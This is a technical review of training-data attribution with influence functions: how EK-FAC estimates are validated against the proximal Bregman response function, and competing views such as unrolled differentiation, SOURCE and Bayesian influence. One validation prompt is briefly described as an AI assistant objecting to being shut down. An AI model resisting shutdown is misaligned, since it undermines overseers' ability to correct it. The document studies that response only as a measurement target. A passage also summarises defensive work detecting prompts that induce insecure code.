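$$(G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} v \approx \sum_i \frac{u_i^\top v}{\Lambda_i + \lambda}\, u_i.$$

The eigendecompositions take the most computation, but they are done only once per model. After that, each new measurement takes a few matrix multiplications. $A$'s eigenvectors, $B$'s eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ must stay in memory, and for the example layer they come to 5.25 numbers per weight. To save memory in their largest models, Grosse and colleagues also split the blocks within each layer into smaller ones.

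Because the inverse takes so little compute, most of the computation goes into the gradients of the candidate training sequences. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining, and doing this separately for each prompt would multiply the total. One of their remedies was to score only the 10,000 sequences with the most word overlap with the prompt, though this misses any influence between texts that share ideas but not words. The other was to compute each sequence's gradient once and use it for many prompts. That requires holding all the prompts' gradients in memory, so they compressed each gradient matrix to rank 32, which introduced negligible error in the scores. They searched at least 10 million sequences this way.

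Because EK-FAC's block structure ignores interactions between layers, each influence score is a sum of separate contributions, one per layer, so one can see where in the network an influence arises. On average, influence was spread roughly evenly over the layers.

### The validation by Grosse and colleagues

They first tested EK-FAC on networks small enough for them to compute the PBRF accurately: two-hidden-layer MLPs for the Concrete and Energy regression datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. They chose one random test example as the measurement and 500 random training examples, then computed the Pearson correlation between the influence estimates and the changes under the PBRF. They averaged this correlation over 10 test examples. To find the PBRF, they minimized the PBO until it converged, using Adam with batches of 512 examples.

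They compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with the plain gradient dot product, which leaves out curvature. On every dataset, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated more strongly with the PBRF than the dot product. EK-FAC was about as good as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when they computed influence for several measurements, even counting the time to fit EK-FAC. The correlations appear only in a chart, not as numbers in the text.

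As the damping $\lambda$ grows, the PBRF approaches the response that the dot product predicts, so with very strong damping all three estimators would have agreed. Instead, they differed clearly and the dot product did poorly, which shows that $\lambda$ was small enough for curvature to matter.

They then repeated the test on the 810-million-parameter language model, with five prompts in place of the test examples. Two are factual, one about the Canadian prime minister and one about how economists measure inflation. In another, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. Again, EK-FAC and LiSSA performed similarly, and both beat the dot product.

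This is the main evidence that influence estimates approximate the PBRF in a sizable language model. It goes well beyond Bae and colleagues' test, which used a two-layer Transformer and 20 training examples per measurement rather than 500. With 500 independent examples, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.5 narrows to about 0.43 to 0.56.

The reference is less certain here, though. Grosse and colleagues say that minimizing the PBO for a large model is very noisy, and that they couldn't be confident of doing it accurately. They describe the language model's PBRF as an approximation reached after "a large number of Adam optimization steps", without saying how many. If an estimate disagrees with this reference, the estimate may be wrong, or the optimizer may not have reached the minimum.

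An unfinished optimization would probably favour the dot product over EK-FAC. At $\theta^s$, the divergences and the distance penalty have zero gradient, so a first step of ordinary gradient descent on the PBO moves the parameters along $-\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$, which is the response implicit in the dot product. Curvature affects the result only in later steps, when the gradients of the divergences are no longer zero. Adam rescales the steps, so this argument isn't exact, but it suggests that EK-FAC's advantage over the dot product does not come from stopping the optimization too soon.

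The description of the experiment also doesn't specify which parameters the optimizer could change. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the MLP layers of the language models. They treated the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed, along with the embeddings and normalization parameters. Their reasons were that the MLP layers contain most of the parameters and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there, but they acknowledge that this choice probably misses some influence. Scores that use only the MLP weights correspond to a PBO in which only those weights can change. If the reference allowed every parameter to change, some of the disagreement would come from this mismatch rather than from EK-FAC.

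Nobody checked the estimates for the larger models against the PBRF. The 52-billion-parameter model produced many of the paper's most interesting findings, and its curvature approximation was coarser than the one that passed the test, because it divided each layer into smaller blocks. EK-FAC would probably still beat the dot product at that size, since it did so on every smaller network, but it is harder to guess how closely it would match the PBRF.

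Pearson correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores have the right scale. If every estimate were ten times too large, the correlation would be unchanged. That doesn't matter for ranking sequences, but Grosse and colleagues also interpret the magnitudes. They take a score of 1 to mean that one more copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight prompts they plotted had a sequence scoring above 1, so they concluded that the model learned these completions from many sequences rather than a handful. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the scale of the scores, which the validation doesn't test.

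They also acknowledge that they measure only how well their estimates match the PBRF, not how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They expect estimates this close to the trained parameters to miss strongly nonlinear events, such as the formation of complex circuits or a wholesale rearrangement of the model's internal representations. They studied only pretrained models, so the scores concern what made a response possible before fine-tuning, not why the fine-tuned assistant was more likely to give it than other responses.

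### A different penalty in each layer

Grosse and colleagues set the damping constant $\lambda$ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the mean of that layer's eigenvalues $\Lambda_i$. The matching PBO therefore has a separate distance penalty for each layer. The example below applies this rule to two hypothetical layers whose mean curvatures differ by a factor of 100.

| | Layer with high curvature | Layer with low curvature |
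|---|---|---|
| Mean eigenvalue | 1 | 0.01 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Penalty for moving the weights a distance of 1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Multiplier for a flat direction | 10 | 1,000 |

The weights can change much more freely in the layer with low curvature. This is reasonable because distances in different layers aren't comparable. Suppose we rewrite one layer so that it stores each weight as a tenth of its original value and multiplies by ten when using it. The network computes the same function, but making the same change to that function now moves the stored weights only a tenth as far. With a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty for that change would fall to a hundredth. With the proportional rule, the curvature and $\lambda$ both rise a hundredfold, so the penalty stays the same.

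The rule still involves a choice, and the mean can misrepresent a layer's typical curvature. If 1% of the directions have curvature 1 and the rest have curvature 0.0001, the mean is about 0.01 and $\lambda$ is about 0.001. This $\lambda$ hardly affects the 1%, but it is ten times the curvature of the other directions, so within those directions the score is close to a scaled gradient dot product. The penalty also changes from one model to the next, so when Grosse and colleagues compare influential sequences for the 810-million and 52-billion-parameter models, the penalty differs as well as the model.

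### Testing estimates for groups of examples

*Groups Don't Move as One* (October 2026) cites two other papers for using the PBRF as a benchmark. A 2023 paper by Dhawan and colleagues used it to evaluate approximations of how far a network's outputs have moved, and a 2024 paper by Klochkov and Liu used it to evaluate solvers for inverse-Hessian-vector products. Grosse and colleagues modelled their experiments partly on the 2023 paper.

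*Groups Don't Move as One* tests how well the usual sum of individual scores predicts the PBRF when a group of examples is removed at once. The experiments used a logistic regression trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, an MLP trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, and a nine-layer ResNet trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each setting, the researchers drew 100 random groups, minimized the PBO once for each group, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test examples.

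They reported rank correlation and $R^2$. Here $R^2$ is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the variation in the true changes. The predictions are not rescaled, so $R^2$, unlike a correlation, falls when they are too large or too small.

Group size matters because the influence formula leaves the removed examples' curvature in $G$. Suppose a group contributes 30% of the curvature along the direction in which its removal moves the parameters. Removing the group leaves 70% of that curvature, so the parameters move $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ times as far as the formula predicts. If this happened for every group, the formula would rank the groups perfectly, but each prediction would be 30% too small. If the true changes averaged zero, $R^2$ would be $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$.

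The paper tests several corrections. The simplest keeps the direction of the predicted change and rescales its length, using an objective that subtracts the group's curvature. A second splits the group into two clusters with similar gradients and chooses a separate multiplier for each cluster's contribution. The full correction uses the reduced curvature without restricting the direction. These are the median results over the test examples.

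| Model and share removed | Rank correlation, usual sum | $R^2$, usual sum | $R^2$, rescaled | $R^2$, two clusters | $R^2$, full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 10% | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.946 | 0.985 | – |
| Logistic regression, 30% | 0.984 | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| MLP, 1% | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 1.00 | – |
| MLP, 10% | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
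| MLP, 30% | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.964 | 0.968 | – |
| ResNet, 1% | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | – |

The usual sum ranks groups almost perfectly, even when a group contains 30% of the training data. Its errors are mainly in the magnitude of the effect, and they grow with group size. The uncorrected sum is therefore good enough in these settings if the goal is only to find which of several groups has the largest effect under the PBRF.

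The ResNet result is surprising, since removing 1% of the data should remove only about 1% of the curvature in a typical direction. Yet simple rescaling raised $R^2$ from 0.891 to 0.965, so the groups must have supplied much more than 1% of the curvature along the relevant directions. This is probably because removing a group moves the parameters in directions that change the predictions on that group, and the group's own examples contribute more curvature in those directions than other examples do.

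The sum can also hide differences within a group, since a total near zero may mean either that no member matters or that large positive and negative contributions cancel. The paper measures these differences by the variance of the members' scores. For groups of 1%, higher variance was associated with a larger squared error in the sum. The median rank correlations were 0.865 for the logistic regression, 0.701 for the MLP and 0.525 for the ResNet. For groups of 50%, all three were below 0.15, so the variance is a useful warning of error in the sum for small groups but not for large ones.

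Small clusters can matter a lot. In one MNIST group of 6,000 images, the clustering separated three images from the rest, and for several digits the two clusters had opposite effects on the test loss. Across all 100 groups, dropping the smaller cluster's contribution from the prediction cut the median $R^2$ from 0.995 to 0.636.

These references are more reliable than the language model's. For the logistic regression, the optimizer ran until the gradient was almost exactly zero, and for the other two models it finished in double precision. However, for the logistic regression and the MLP, the search for the PBRF started at the usual influence estimate. If the MLP's optimizer stopped short of the minimum, the reference would be too close to the estimate being tested. The ResNet doesn't have this problem because its search started at $\theta^s$.

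The high correlations also come from favourable conditions. The damping constants were 0.01 for the logistic regression, about 0.1 for the MLP and about 0.3 for the ResNet. Bae and colleagues used 0.001 for most of their networks and found that stronger damping makes the PBRF easier to approximate. The researchers also finished each model's training with a full-batch optimizer, which brings it nearer to convergence than the early-stopped networks that motivated the PBRF. The results show that the usual sum can track the PBRF for large groups, but it may not do so with weaker damping.

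### Using or citing the response without measuring agreement

*Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) uses the PBO to estimate how uncertain a classifier should be about a new input, rather than for attribution. It adds the input to the training data with each possible label in turn, refits the model, and records the probability the refitted model gives that label. It then divides each probability by their sum to get the final prediction. If the refitted models give three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the prediction is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the model can fit all three labels equally well, the prediction is one third for each.

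A large network can fit almost any label if its weights are free to move, so unrestricted refitting would always end in complete uncertainty. The PBO prevents this by keeping the refitted model close to the original. Ng and colleagues want this restriction because they are asking how easily a label fits with what the model already predicts. Their use of the PBO is therefore easier to justify than its use as a stand-in for retraining.

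They also found that the restriction can be too tight when a model is overconfident on its training data, because the divergences can stop it from fitting a label it considers very unlikely. They therefore reduce the model's confidence by scaling its output scores before computing the loss and the divergences, which changes the PBO and its influence function. They compare their estimates with the ground-truth value of the complexity measure they want to approximate, which is a more direct test for their purpose than agreement with the standard PBRF.

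Several recent papers instead cite the PBRF to explain what their scores mean, and support the scores with other kinds of evidence. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for training sentences that help a language model learn a grammatical rule without containing an example of it. They interpret an influence score as the response of the trained model's grammatical preferences to upweighting a sentence, and say that it is not a direct prediction of retraining. But they tested the scores by retraining from scratch without the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences of this kind. Across 15 grammatical phenomena, this lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The result supports their selection of sentences whether or not the scores match the PBRF.

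Their score also differs from the one the PBRF justifies, because they divide the usual score by $\sqrt{g^\top C g}$, where $g$ is a sentence's gradient and $C$ is the EK-FAC approximation of $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$. This stops sentences with large gradients from dominating. A sentence whose gradient is ten times as large as another's, in the same direction, has ten times the influence on the PBRF but the same normalized score. In terms of the PBO, the normalized score measures how much the preferences change, near $\theta^s$, for a given increase in the divergences and distance penalty. This is a sensible measure, but it can rank sentences differently from the PBRF.

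Dixon and colleagues also adjust their scores, which they then use to weight steering examples. Within each layer, they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which keeps the order of the examples but removes differences in scale between layers. Their evidence is that the weighted examples steer a model better, for instance away from toxic text. Better steering could come from a good approximation of the PBRF, or from any other score that happens to pick out clear examples of the concept.

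The link is looser still in Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*. They try to detect batches of prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. For each piece of generated code, they estimate how far the parameters would move if that code had more weight, and test whether these distances differ from those for harmless prompts. They use the PBRF to interpret a large distance as a sign that the model can't accommodate the code without departing from its usual predictions.

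To reduce the computation, they drop the eigenvalue correction and keep only one of K-FAC's two factors in each layer. They compute either $VA^{-1}$ or $B^{-1}V$ instead of K-FAC's $B^{-1}VA^{-1}$, which treats the missing factor as the identity matrix. If that factor had eigenvalues of 100 and 1, K-FAC would shrink the first direction a hundredfold relative to the second, while their version would leave both unchanged. They also scale the gradients to the same length before fitting the factors, and because their models' training data is undisclosed, they use a public collection of code in its place. The corresponding PBO would penalize changes in the model's predictions on that collection.

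The detector separates contaminated from harmless batches with an AUROC of up to 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Quinzan and colleagues acknowledge that they need a test statistic, not a faithful influence score, so the shortcuts are reasonable for their purpose. But a large distance under this approximation might not be large under the PBRF, and good detection doesn't rule that out. One could test this on a small code model by minimizing the PBO for a few hundred pieces of generated code and comparing the resulting distances with the approximate ones.

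## Whether the same formula also predicts the outcome of training

The PBRF describes how a trained network responds to a change in the data while it is kept near its current state. A rival view is that attribution should predict what the same training procedure would have produced from different data. A response local to $\theta^s$ doesn't account for how training reached that point, which can determine how much an example matters.

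The clearest case in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a network that trains on one dataset and then on another. Suppose the same text appears once at the start of training and once at the end. Both copies have the same gradient at $\theta^s$, so the influence formula gives them the same score, even if later training erased most of what the network learned from the first copy. Bae and Grosse worked on both this paper and the 2022 paper that proposed the PBRF, so the two views don't come from opposing camps.

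### Differentiating through a training run

Training is a long chain of small updates, and one can differentiate each of them. Take gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_k$ at step $k$, and upweight $z$ by $\epsilon$ throughout:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\left[\nabla R(\theta_k) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_k)\right].$$

Let $r_k$ be the derivative of $\theta_k$ with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$, and $H_k$ the Hessian of the training loss at $\theta_k$. Then $r_0 = 0$ and

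$$r_{k+1} = (I - \eta_k H_k)\,r_k - \eta_k\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

In unrolled differentiation, each training step adds a new contribution from $z$, while the curvature shrinks or amplifies the earlier contributions. With minibatches, $z$ contributes only at steps whose batch contains it. The method works whether or not training converges, and it never inverts a matrix.

The earlier example of fitting one number to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 shows the difference if training starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and stops after ten steps. Training then ends at 2.61 instead of 4. The table gives the change from removing the 10.

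| Method | Change in $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Repeating the ten steps with zero weight on the 10 | −1.19 |
| Unrolled derivative | −1.09 |
| Influence formula, $\lambda = 0$ | −1.48 |
| Influence formula, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.74 |
| PBRF, $\lambda = 0$ | −1.85 |
| PBRF, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.82 |

The unrolled derivative comes closest to repeating the run because it accounts for the ten steps. The influence formula would match the repeated run at $\lambda \approx 0.24$, but the definition of the PBRF gives no reason to choose that value. Unfinished training also makes "removal" ambiguous. If we divide the sum of the remaining four losses by four instead of five, every step is 25% larger and the change is −0.98.

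Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative through one fixed training run, with the same initialization and batch order. One can do this by working backwards from the measurement. Set $v_T = \nabla f(\theta_T)$ and $v_k = (I-\eta_k H_k)v_{k+1}$. With full batches, the effect of upweighting $z$ is

$$\frac{df(\theta_T)}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\eta_k\, v_{k+1}^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

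One backward sweep scores every training example, but each new measurement needs its own sweep. Sindlinger and colleagues accept that MAGIC should match leave-one-out retraining more closely than influence functions do, but they left it out of their tests because it scales poorly to many queries. Running the recurrence forwards needs no stored history, but it scales poorly to many removals instead, because it carries an extra vector for each example or group whose removal one wants to predict.

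Fixing the random choices in training removes run-to-run noise, but the result then shows only what this particular run would have produced. Accuracy measured against that result therefore isn't comparable with accuracy measured against an average over many seeds.

Even an exact derivative can poorly predict the effect of removing an example. Where the loss curves downward, the recurrence amplifies earlier changes to the parameters. With a curvature of −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, a change grows by 5% per step, or about 17,000-fold over 200 steps. Predictions from the derivative are then accurate only for very small $\epsilon$, and removing a whole example may require an $\epsilon$ that is far too large.

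### SOURCE: approximating the run from a few checkpoints

Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling of training for a model with more than 300,000 parameters. The backward sweep needs all the intermediate parameters, which take too much memory for a large network. Their method, SOURCE, divides the training run into $L$ segments and treats the Hessian and the gradient of $z$ as having a constant mean within each segment.

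Suppose segment $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ steps, mean learning rate $\eta_\ell$, mean Hessian $H_\ell$ and mean gradient $g_\ell$. Define

$$F_\ell = \left(I - e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell H_\ell}\right)H_\ell^{-1}, \qquad S_\ell = e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell H_\ell}.$$

$F_\ell$ turns the pushes within a segment into a change in the parameters, and $S_\ell$ determines how much of an earlier change survives the segment. The estimated response, averaged over batch orders, is

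$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon}\right] \approx -\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} S_L\cdots S_{\ell+1}\,F_\ell\, g_\ell.$$

If a later segment has $\eta K = 10$, 99% of an earlier change remains in a direction with curvature 0.001, 37% with curvature 0.1, and almost nothing with curvature 1. Because of this decay, SOURCE can give an early and a late copy of the same text different scores.

With only one segment, the result is close to the influence formula. In a direction with curvature $h$, the multiplier is $(1-e^{-\eta K h})/h$, which behaves much like $1/(h+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. The comparison below uses $\eta K = 10$, so $\lambda = 0.1$.

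| Curvature $h$ | One segment of training | Damped inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.90 |

The influence formula also follows approximately from a finite training run. The learning rate and the number of steps then determine $\lambda$, and doubling the length of training halves it. But the gradient and Hessian in this derivation are averages over the run, while the PBRF uses those of the final network.

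Bae, Lin and colleagues mainly evaluated SOURCE with the linear datamodeling score. They drew 100 random subsets, each containing half the training data, retrained several times on each, and averaged the measurement. The score is the rank correlation between these averages and each subset's summed attribution scores. These are the results for an MLP on FashionMNIST, using attribution scores from one trained model or averaged over ten. TracIn adds up gradient dot products over saved checkpoints and ignores curvature.

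| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaging weights within segments | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE predicts retraining better than influence functions do, but some of its lead could come from better damping. The influence functions in the comparison used $\lambda = 10^{-8}$, which is practically no damping. The MLP trained for about 1,900 steps with an effective learning rate of 0.3, which implies damping of about 0.0018, close to the 0.001 that the 2022 PBRF experiments mostly used. SOURCE's knowledge of the training run probably contributes as well, since three segments usually did better than one.

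SOURCE also had the best scores in settings chosen to be difficult for influence functions. When the researchers randomized 30% of the FashionMNIST labels and stopped training after three epochs, influence functions did worse than TracIn. In another test, they trained a model on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and asked how the first stage affected the final model. On CIFAR-10, however, another method scored higher than SOURCE when each could use ten models. Every method's correlation dropped sharply when only one example was removed, which the researchers attribute to noise in retraining.

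Linear models give clearer evidence about convergence because they have no competing minima. After three epochs, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did, and the gap narrowed with longer training. At the exact optimum, influence functions predicted these results well, even when only one training example was removed. So the local formula can predict the outcome of training if training converges.

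With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. Averaging the weights within three segments reduces this to about three times as much. SOURCE also needs the learning rates and step counts, which outsiders often lack. Bae, Lin and colleagues warn that during the pretraining of a large transformer, gradients and curvature may change too drastically for a few segments to describe them.

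### The distribution of trained models

Even an exact account of one run depends on its random seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore attribute changes in the whole distribution of outcomes. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of the measurement over training runs on dataset $D$. They define the distributional influence of $z$ as

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\left(P_D,\; P_{D\setminus z}\right),$$

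where $\Delta$ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. If it is the difference in means, this is the average effect of leaving out $z$. It could also be the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move the probability in one distribution to obtain the other.

Which examples look important can depend on whether influence is measured on the mean or the variance across training runs. In a small regression problem, removing one point barely moved the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree much more. For MLPs on the Concrete and MNIST datasets, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets by their effect on the mean and by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 8% and 11%, about as much as expected by chance. An influence score that predicts the average well may therefore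 be useless for someone who wants more consistent training runs.

On this view, poor agreement with leave-one-out retraining can come from noise alone. On the Concrete dataset, predictions from unrolled differentiation barely correlated with individual retrained models. When the researchers averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and measured means approached 0.9. They conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". The result shows that the effect of one example is measurable on a small dataset, but not that the influence formula predicts it, because the predictions came from unrolled differentiation.

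Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared influence functions directly with unrolling. Late in training on the Concrete dataset, the changes predicted by the two methods had a correlation of about 0.9, and agreement was better with smaller learning rates. But every method except unrolling did poorly at ranking subsets by their effect on the variance. Influence functions may still find extreme cases. The researchers used them to choose MNIST examples whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance, and retraining without those examples did reduce it.

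Another problem was that EK-FAC scores can rank examples well but still be wrong in scale by a large factor. To correct this without retraining, the researchers compared the approximate curvature with exact Hessian-vector products and rescaled the scores. The same check would be useful whenever people interpret the size of a score, as Grosse and colleagues did for language models.

### How the influence formula arises from the distributional view

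Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove two theorems that lead from distributions of trained models to the influence formula. The first follows $r_k$ to the end of a long run. Once the parameters have settled at a minimum $\theta^\star$, $r$ stops changing only if

$$r = (I-\eta H)\,r - \eta\nabla L(z,\theta^\star), \qquad\text{so}\qquad Hr = -\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

If $H$ is invertible, this is the classical influence function. If the minimum has flat directions, the curvature doesn't act on them, and $r$ can retain whatever training left there. The theorem therefore says that $r_k$ approaches the set of vectors of the form

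$$-H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star) + r_{\text{flat}}.$$

The pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. The influence formula omits the vector $r_{\text{flat}}$, which lies in the flat directions and depends on the history of the run.

The theorem does not require a convex loss or a unique minimum, which is a real advance on the classical derivation. Its main assumptions are these:

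- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to an infinite total.
- The run stays bounded and approaches a local minimum, with gradient descent near the minima converging fast enough.
- The nonzero eigenvalues at the minima stay clear of zero.
- The gradient of $z$ has no component in the flat directions. Otherwise, $r$ would grow without limit.

Nearly flat directions make the limit hard to reach in practice. Convergence along a direction with curvature $h$ takes on the order of $1/(\eta h)$ steps, or 100,000 for $\eta = 0.1$ and $h = 0.0001$. The omitted vector $r_{\text{flat}}$ may matter less. On the Concrete dataset, it barely affected the prediction because the gradient of the measurement had only a tiny component in the flat directions. For linear and logistic regression, $r_{\text{flat}}$ is zero throughout training.

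The second theorem replaces the training run with an idealized distribution over parameters,

$$p_\epsilon(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\beta\left[R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\right]\right).$$

As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the global minima. In that limit, for small $\epsilon$, no smooth map that shifts each $\theta$ by $\epsilon$ times some vector turns the original distribution into the reweighted one more accurately than the influence formula does. The proof assumes that the loss on $z$ is the same at every global minimum. This holds if they all fit $z$ perfectly, but otherwise it is a strong condition. If some minima fit $z$ better than others, changing the weight on $z$ would move probability between them, and shifting each $\theta$ slightly can't reproduce that.

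Both theorems use the full Hessian of the training loss rather than $G$, and any damping comes from the weight decay used in training rather than a free constant $\lambda$. Even in their EK-FAC experiments, which do approximate $G$, the researchers discarded small eigenvalues instead of damping them. The default cutoff was a ten-thousandth of the layer's largest eigenvalue. If the largest is 1, a direction with curvature 0.0002 gets a multiplier of 5,000 and one with curvature 0.00005 gets zero. Damping with $\lambda = 0.001$ would give 833 and 952.

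The theorems are compatible with the PBRF reading, and under some conditions the two lead to the same formula. If training has converged and the network fits its data perfectly, so that $H = G$, and if the gradient of $z$ has no component in the flat directions, the damped formula approaches the pseudoinverse formula as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. The same formula then gives both the local response and the limit of the training response, apart from $r_{\text{flat}}$.

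The theorems give no guarantee for an early-stopped network, while the formula with $G+\lambda I$ is still the exact slope of the PBRF. The theorems therefore can't replace the PBRF as an explanation of what the scores mean for such a network. They also don't support the choice of the PBRF as a target, since none of their assumptions holds the network to its present predictions. They do give a reason to expect well-trained networks' influence scores to provide some information about retraining, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard as the proper goal.

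### A local posterior in place of an inverse Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the final network but replace its single set of parameters with a cloud of nearby ones. The cloud has density

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-N R(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\right),$$

so it favours parameters that have a low training loss and lie close to $\theta^s$. In Bayesian terms this is a local posterior. Adding a fraction $w$ of another copy of $z$ multiplies the density by $e^{-wL(z,\theta)}$. Differentiating the average measurement with respect to $w$ at zero gives the local Bayesian influence function:

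$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,f) = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(L(z,\theta),\, f(\theta)\right).$$

If the networks in the cloud that do better on $z$ also tend to do better on a test example, then $z$ helps with that example. No matrix inverse appears, because the shape of the cloud already reflects the curvature.

For a tight cloud around a minimum, one recovers the damped influence function. The loss is then nearly quadratic, and the cloud is roughly Gaussian with covariance $\frac{1}{N}(H+\frac{\gamma}{N}I)^{-1}$. Treating $L$ and $f$ as linear over the cloud gives

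$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,f) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top\left(H+\tfrac{\gamma}{N}I\right)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

This is the usual estimate for one extra copy of $z$, with $\lambda = \gamma/N$. The local posterior has the same distance penalty as the PBO, but uses the real training loss instead of the Bregman divergences. If training is unfinished, the centre of the posterior therefore moves away from $\theta^s$ towards lower loss. A wider posterior also captures effects that a quadratic approximation misses.

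Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance by taking noisy gradient steps around $\theta^s$ and recording the losses on all the training and query examples at each sampled network. This avoids EK-FAC's initial fit and works with any differentiable architecture. It suits a small number of queries, or influences between individual tokens, whereas EK-FAC takes less compute when many queries share the same fit. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, the scores linked "She" with "elle" and "3" with "three".

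The method and EK-FAC often chose similar or identical training images for an image classifier. Kreer and colleagues also report that the method matches the best influence-function methods at predicting the results of retraining. But sampling error limits how weak an effect it can detect. With 1,000 independent draws, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.03, and successive noisy steps are not independent. The quantity also depends on $\gamma$ and the sampling temperature, which play a role like that of $\lambda$, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose either setting.

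### Further training as the reference

Someone who has only the final network can't reconstruct its training run, but can continue training with and without extra weight on $z$ and compare the results. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution* (Wei et al., 2024) proposes further training as the reference in this situation, subtracting the effect of the extra steps and averaging over random choices. Two-stage leave-one-out retraining uses a similar subtraction.

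If the curvature stays constant during $K$ further steps, and the gradient of $z$ changes little, the difference between the two runs along curvature $h$ is the gradient of $z$ in that direction times

$$-\epsilon\,\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}.$$

After one step, the multiplier is $-\epsilon\eta$, as in the gradient dot product. As the number of steps $K$ grows, it approaches $-\epsilon/h$, as in the undamped influence formula. Li and colleagues found almost no relation between the rankings these two extremes produce. Between them, the relation $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$ from SOURCE roughly applies again. With a learning rate of 0.01, $\lambda = 0.001$ corresponds to about 100,000 further steps.

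Wei and colleagues found that methods using only gradients sometimes approximated further training well, but got worse as training continued. Influence functions were more stable, though less accurate than one might expect. Schioppa and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, argue that two runs that begin with almost the same objective move apart in parameter space, and that the predictive power of influence functions fades with training time even when training is deterministic. A reference that uses too few steps thus resembles the gradient dot product, while one that uses too many may no longer be predictable from $\theta^s$.

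### What would separate the readings

The targets also differ in what someone needs in order to estimate them.

| Target | What an estimate requires |
|---|---|
| PBRF | The final network and its training data |
| Local Bayesian response | The same, plus many sampled networks near $\theta^s$ |
| Further training | The same as for the PBRF, plus repeated continuations to average out noise |
| Average training response (SOURCE) | A few checkpoints, the learning rates and the step counts |
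| Response of one fixed run (MAGIC) | The full run, stored or replayed |
| Distribution of trained models | Estimates from several runs, or many retrained models for direct measurement |

The existing experiments don't directly compare the main readings. The 2022 tests measured the PBRF but compared it with the noisy results of removing single examples. The tests of SOURCE and distributional attribution averaged many retraining runs but did not measure the PBRF.

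One could test this directly by saving a network at several points in training and computing, at each point, the PBRF, the unrolled response, and the average result of many retraining runs of the same length, for a range of values of $\lambda$. If the influence formula describes only the local response, it should agree with the PBRF at every point but not with retraining at any of them. If it also predicts the outcome of training, its agreement with retraining should rise as the network converges, as it did for the linear models. The best $\lambda$ for predicting retraining should also fall roughly in proportion to $1/(\eta K)$ as the run gets longer.

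One could test whether the timing of an example matters by training many networks that see it only once, early in half of the runs and late in the other half, and measuring the average effect of removing it in each group. SOURCE predicts that the early example will have lost most of its effect in high-curvature directions. The influence formula has no term for when the example appeared, so its predictions for the two groups can differ only if the final networks differ. This test would matter most for language models, which may see much of their pretraining text only once.

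## Whether agreement with the proximal Bregman response makes influence scores useful

Anyone who acts on an influence score assumes both that the score approximates the PBRF and that the PBRF answers their question. The agreement experiments support the first assumption fairly well for small networks and less certainly for language models. They can't support the second, because they only compare two numbers computed from the same trained network. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the first.

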